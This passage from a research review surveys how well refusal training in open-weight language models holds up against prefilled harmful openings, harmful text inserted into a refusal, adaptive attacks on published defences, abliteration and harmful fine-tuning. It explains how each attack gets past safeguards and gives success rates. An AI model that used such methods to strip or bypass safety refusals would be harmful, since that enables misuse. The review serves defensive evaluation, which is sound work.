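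That protection does not last. When the researchers forced a refusal and then supplied the opening of a harmful reply, a few tokens undid most of the safety of the models without this training. The trained Llama model gave way more gradually. The trained Qwen model did only slightly better than its original version, and the difference vanished with longer openings. Ma and colleagues state that they did not design the training to defend against a user who can write in the assistant's turn.

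Resampling was less of a problem. Over 1,248 samples per model with varied decoding settings, the trained models almost never switched to deciding to comply. The untrained Llama model also rarely switched, but when it did, the reply was harmful about two-thirds of the time.

### Deeper refusal or another place to write

These results support the view that a reasoning stage can make refusal deeper, provided that training uses it. RECAP models recover from hundreds of words of harmful reasoning without depending on one fixed point, so their refusal is hard to call shallow in Qi and colleagues' sense. After a supplied opening, the first sign of reconsideration came in the first quarter of the model's own reasoning for 31.1% of requests, and in the second half for 36.8%.

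The objection is that this training only moves the point where refusal is decided, and that a local user can write there too. ShallowDefend fits the objection closely, because its safety rests largely on a line that the user can fill in, and that safety weakens as the user writes past the line. GPT-OSS also fits. In the FAR.AI survey, it resisted most prefills in its reasoning but almost none once the researchers skipped the reasoning and wrote the start of the answer.

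The objection is still open for RECAP and SARA because their tests supplied harmful reasoning but let the model begin the answer itself. Brůna and colleagues found that harmful reasoning weakens refusal mostly in combination with a prefilled answer. The safe-answer rates of 96% to 99% therefore apply to a user who stops writing at the end of the reasoning, but a local user can also write the start of the answer. A developer could extend RECAP's method by continuing the flawed text into the answer and rewarding recovery there, much as Qi and colleagues did for models without a reasoning stage.

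A model trained this way could still produce harmful content in its reasoning, which the user can read. In 12% of cases, the RECAP model first reconsidered in the last quarter of its reasoning, and by then it may already have written most of what the user wanted. Training favours stopping sooner only if the reward penalises harmful content in the reasoning itself, as it does in SARA and SAVeR².

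## Retests of the fixes, and what no refusal training covers

A local user can read the paper that describes a defence, try thousands of attack variations on their own copy of the model, and keep whatever works. A convincing test of the training methods described so far therefore needs testers who know how the defence works and attacks that the training didn't include.

### Tests by people who know the defence

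*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in text the model reads. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but in the retests the rate was above 90% for most of the defences. The researchers adapted existing kinds of attack to each defence. Typically, a program proposed a batch of attacks, scored the results and built the next batch from the best ones.

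Three of the 12 defences had trained the model on examples of attacks, much as recovery training does. One of them, Meta SecAlign, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of the adapted ones. Another, Circuit Breakers, trains a model to scramble its hidden states when it processes harmful content. The adapted attack succeeded against it 100% of the time on HarmBench. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a separate team also reached 100% against Circuit Breakers after making only three changes to an attack from the original evaluation.

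Knowing how a defence works helps an attacker. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs the model twice, the second time with a harmless task in place of the user's, and compares what the model does in each run. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how MELON worked.

These rates apply to an attacker with plenty of computing power, and none comes from a prefill test, so they don't predict how well recovery training would work. But they are a good reason to distrust a near-zero rate on a fixed list of attacks.

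Some protection carries over to unfamiliar attacks. *ReSI* (2026) describes a safety-training method and tests it on four models, using attacks left out of the training. The success rate of H-CoT, which SARA and RECAP resisted poorly, fell from 72–100% to 0–18%. X-Teaming, which spreads a request over several messages, still succeeded 17–43% of the time. Both attacks are older than ReSI, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who has studied the defence.

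Nasr and colleagues draw a parallel with image classifiers. Training classifiers on a fixed set of attacks failed. Training helped only when the training program kept searching for new attacks on the current model, and it helped only against the kinds of attack the program searched for. Lyu and colleagues apply a small version of this idea to harmful text in a model's reply.

### Harmful text inside a refusal

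Lyu and colleagues tested whether a model that can recover from a harmful opening can also recover from harmful text later in the reply. In their insertion test, they cut off a refusal at a random point, added the beginning of a harmful answer, and let the model continue. A prefill is the special case where the cut comes before the first word.

They further trained three copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same safety data. The first copy learned plain refusals. The second learned to refuse after a 50-token harmful opening, which is a fixed-length version of Qi and colleagues' recovery training. The third learned to resume a refusal interrupted by 50 harmful tokens. The table gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI for four lengths of harmful text, averaged over three runs.

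| Trained on | Harmful text in the test | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 75 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | At the start | 75.3% | 80.4% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| Plain refusals | Inside a refusal | 76.6% | 80.4% | 83.6% | 85.8% |
| Harmful openings | At the start | 3.8% | 9.0% | 13.2% | 20.9% |
| Harmful openings | Inside a refusal | 18.4% | 22.3% | 27.6% | 34.3% |
| Insertions | At the start | 6.5% | 11.0% | 13.5% | 21.2% |
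| Insertions | Inside a refusal | 2.7% | 3.4% | 4.8% | 5.9% |

The position of the harmful text made almost no difference for the model trained on plain refusals. The reply had opened exactly as safety training intended, but this gave no protection against what came next.

Training on harmful openings helped the model recover from harmful text both at the start of a reply and in the middle of a refusal, but it helped much less in the middle of a refusal. With 25 harmful tokens, the model was nearly five times as likely to fail there as at the start of a reply. This is probably because the harmful text in training always came directly after the request, so part of what the model learned was specific to that position.

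For the third copy, Lyu and colleagues trained on the worst of many insertion points. For each example, the program picks 32 random positions in the refusal, inserts the harmful text at each, and computes a score:

Φ = H − R

H is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the next stretch of the harmful answer. R is the same average for a short return to refusal, using the most likely of four prepared wordings. The score Φ is H − R. For example, if H is −0.5 and R is −3.0 at one position, Φ is 2.5, and if H is −1.2 and R is −1.0 at another, Φ is −0.2. The program chooses the first position, where the harmful continuation is most likely relative to refusal, and trains the model to refuse from there. It computes the scores with the current model, so it moves on to other positions as training fixes the weakest ones.

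This reduced the success rate of insertions to between 2.7% and 5.9%. With harmful text at the start of the reply, the results were much the same as for the copy trained on harmful openings. But the low insertion rates again come from testing a copy on the same kind of attack it had trained on. On Gemma 2 9B, prefills succeeded more often after training on insertions (13.8% to 29.2%) than after training on openings (7.1% to 22.6%). This may be because the start of the reply is only one of many positions the program can draw. A developer could train on both openings and insertions.

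The evidence of wider transfer comes from attacks that change the request. On 200 HarmBench requests, insertion training lowered the success rate of GCG on Llama 2 from 34.5% to 2.5%. It also lowered the success rates of two attacks in which another language model rewrites the prompt, from 7.5% and 5.5% to 1.0% each. These results are compared only with the original Llama 2, so they don't show whether training on insertions gave more protection than training on harmful openings would have.

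### What "deep" means when failure rises with length

In every row of the table, the success rate rises with the length of the harmful text. For the model trained on harmful openings, a prefill of 100 tokens worked more than five times as often as one of 25. Part of this rise may come from exceeding the 50 tokens used in training, but the rate had already more than doubled between 25 and 50 tokens. A longer harmful passage also gives the model more of a pattern to continue, whatever length a developer chooses for training.

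Deep alignment could mean that a model can return to refusing late in its reply, or that it can do so after a long stretch of harmful text. In Qi and colleagues' training, these are the same thing because the harmful text always begins at the first token. Lyu and colleagues' tests separate them. Their insertion-trained model recovers well from short harmful passages in the middle of a reply, but fails about a fifth of the time after a 100-token harmful opening. A curve of recovery rate against the length of the harmful text, measured at several positions, would describe a model better than the label "deep".

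A hundred tokens is only about 75 words, so a local user could easily supply more, but the user has to find or write that text. A model that complies only after several hundred words of correct instructions adds less to what the user already has than one that complies after a sentence.

### Users who change the weights

Lyu and colleagues' tests leave the weights alone. Some defences aim to make refusal survive harmful fine-tuning or abliteration as well.

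Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) rehearses the attack during training. The program repeatedly simulates harmful fine-tuning, checks whether the altered model still prefers refusals, and adjusts the original weights so that it does. SEAM, another defence, tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Let g₁ be the gradient for learning harmful answers and g₂ the gradient for learning ordinary ones. SEAM trains the model to make this quantity as low as possible:

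cos(g₁, g₂) = (g₁·g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

If it reaches −1, every small step towards harmful answers is also a step away from useful ones.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR and called it the first method to withstand the paper's tests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that two other groups later found that TAR struggled against fine-tuning and made the model's writing noticeably worse.

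TAR and SEAM are also designed to resist fine-tuning, which an attacker may not need. In May 2026, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reported attack success rates of 16% to 96% against models with these safeguards for prefill, abliteration or both, compared with rates mostly below 10% without an attack. Abliteration accounts for nearly all of that range, since the paper's generic prefill never exceeded 34% on its own.

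On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SEAM barely reduced abliteration's success rate, which was 73% to 96% on three sets of requests, compared with 85% to 97% without SEAM. TAR appeared to work better, at 26% to 62%, but the model's MMLU score fell from 68.0% to 47.4%. The paper also gives two different figures for TAR on HarmBench, 33% and 77%, so its advantage is uncertain.

These rates count a request as a success if any of up to 96 versions of the edit worked, but someone who wants a single altered model has to choose one version. The version that did best in a trial run succeeded against SEAM on 84% of AdvBench requests but only 8% of HarmBench requests.

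The same paper proposes a partial defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates abliteration during training as TAR simulates fine-tuning. On a small Gemma 3 model, ART reduced the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49% and that of prefill from 20% to 5%, but raised the refusal rate on harmless instructions from 0% to 11%. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, abliteration still succeeded 65% of the time, down from 99%, and ART did not change the success rate of fine-tuning. ART and TAR together reduced the success rate of fine-tuning from 76.6% to 43.0% and that of abliteration to 67.0%.

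### Hiding the signal that abliteration removes

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, published in November 2026, take a different approach. INSEP trains the model so that its hidden states for harmful and harmless requests overlap along the direction that abliteration would remove. The quantity to reduce is:

d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average positions of the harmful and harmless requests along the direction, and v₁ and v₂ are their variances. If m₁ is 4, m₂ is 0 and both variances are 1, d is 8. If training moves m₁ to 0.5, d falls to 0.125, and abliteration has little to remove.

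A model could also reach a low d by losing its ability to refuse. To prevent this, the training also rewards the model for refusing and answering the same requests as before, and for refusing after a prefilled opening. The model then has to base refusal on something that abliteration doesn't remove. In a small Llama model trained this way, a more elaborate classifier could still tell the two kinds of request apart almost perfectly, but removing the direction it used did not bring back harmful answers either. This fits Kwon's finding that information about harm and the decision to refuse are separate signals.

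Brugere and colleagues tested seven defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, using four kinds of abliteration and a prefill attack. They report an average harm score from 0 to 1, not a success rate. Across all five attacks, the score was 0.50 for undefended models, 0.35 with ART and 0.08 with INSEP. For prefill alone, it was 0.34 for undefended models, 0.29 with ART and 0.04 with INSEP. INSEP's training included prefilled openings, though not the ones in the test.

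The study also checks whether models with low harm scores still answer harmless requests. After latent adversarial training, the smallest Llama model had a harm score of 0.003 but refused 86% of harmless requests. INSEP's gains don't seem to come from such widespread refusal. With INSEP, Qwen2.5-7B refused 6.4% of harmless requests, compared with 5.1% for the undefended model.

An attacker who searched more widely for the refusal signal raised INSEP's worst-case harm score on a small Llama model to 0.33, still well below the undefended model's 0.80. An extended version of the training lowered that score to 0.13. Fine-tuning is a much bigger problem. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the model with INSEP scored 0.72 and the undefended model 0.73. All seven defences scored within 0.07 of the undefended model, and four scored worse than it.

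Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their main comparison partly because the seven defences performed similarly against it. None offered useful protection against a short training run, which is the study's most important result for a developer deciding whether to release a model. The researchers claim only that INSEP makes it harder to attack a model by estimating its refusal signal.

### Leaving the knowledge out

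*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes an argument that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" around capabilities the model still has. Prefill, format changes, resampling and abliteration can all bypass the wrapper. None of them can bring out a fact the model never learned, so a developer could remove dangerous material from the pretraining text.

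O'Brien and colleagues tried this with biology. Their filter first looks for terms from a list that a language model compiled from papers on sensitive subjects. If a document contains at least two of the terms, a trained classifier decides whether to remove it. This two-step filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document the list flags, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The researchers then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering.

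For safety, the tests used biology questions related to biological threats but fairly harmless in themselves. The public version of this question set is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer gets 46% right. So O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer without seeing the question, and added a version that doesn't show the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general abilities showed no decline.

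The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text. O'Brien and colleagues write that earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, consistently failed within several hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models either, but training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid Circuit Breakers.

Still, 10,000 steps is not much training. The run took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the main obstacle. The material behind their test questions cost over $200,000 to make, and text on actual weapons would probably be harder to obtain. They did not test how much data a determined attacker would need.

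A larger gap is information supplied in the prompt. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Adding Circuit Breakers made them worse at this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. A person who already has the passage could read it, so the model may add little. It could add more for a user who has many technical papers and needs help connecting them.

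Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Other groups removed toxic and generally harmful text from pretraining data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise scientific facts from a small share of documents, while a willingness to be rude or to comply with a harmful request doesn't depend on particular facts. Filtering would probably be difficult for cyberattacks too, because they use the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

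The models in this study were small, had no training as chat assistants and answered only test questions, so the results may not hold for a large modern model. Two later studies refine the method, both using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens, because removing whole documents also discards a lot of harmless text. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, go beyond filtering and train the model during pretraining to be worse at predicting the unwanted text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning data to match an unfiltered model on medical text as one trained with filtering alone.

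### What refusal is worth in an open-weight model

One view is that refusal offers little protection once anyone can download the weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) concludes that there are few ways to defend open-weight models and many ways to compromise them. Removing refusal can be done without making a model much less capable, as abliteration lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score by only one percentage point. One person can also alter a model and upload the result for everyone else. On this view, a developer should judge a release by what the model can do without refusal. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* adds that developers' published documents don't suggest they test this thoroughly.

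The opposing view is that refusal still works on most people who just ask. With no attack, the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to between 5% and 13% of harmful requests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro complied even less often. Refusal can therefore stop someone who asks on impulse and wouldn't look for a way around it. It also helps companies that build products on open-weight models, because their customers can type messages but can't change the weights or the template. Nasr and colleagues make a similar case for filters, which still block some unsophisticated attempts even though skilled attackers get past them.

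None of these studies measured how many people give up after a refusal, so the size of this benefit is unknown. The argument that refusal makes deliberate misuse take more effort is weaker. A prefill can be a single line of text, and downloading an altered copy of the model takes no more skill than downloading the original. Misuse takes substantially more effort only if training forces the user to write a tailored opening, supply a long passage or run a fine-tuning job, and even then the effort is a deterrent only until someone shares the result.

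The case for refusal as a protection for ordinary users is stronger, but it depends on operators keeping refusal intact. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents may weaken refusal unintentionally, so it would need to retest refusal before giving customers access to the model.
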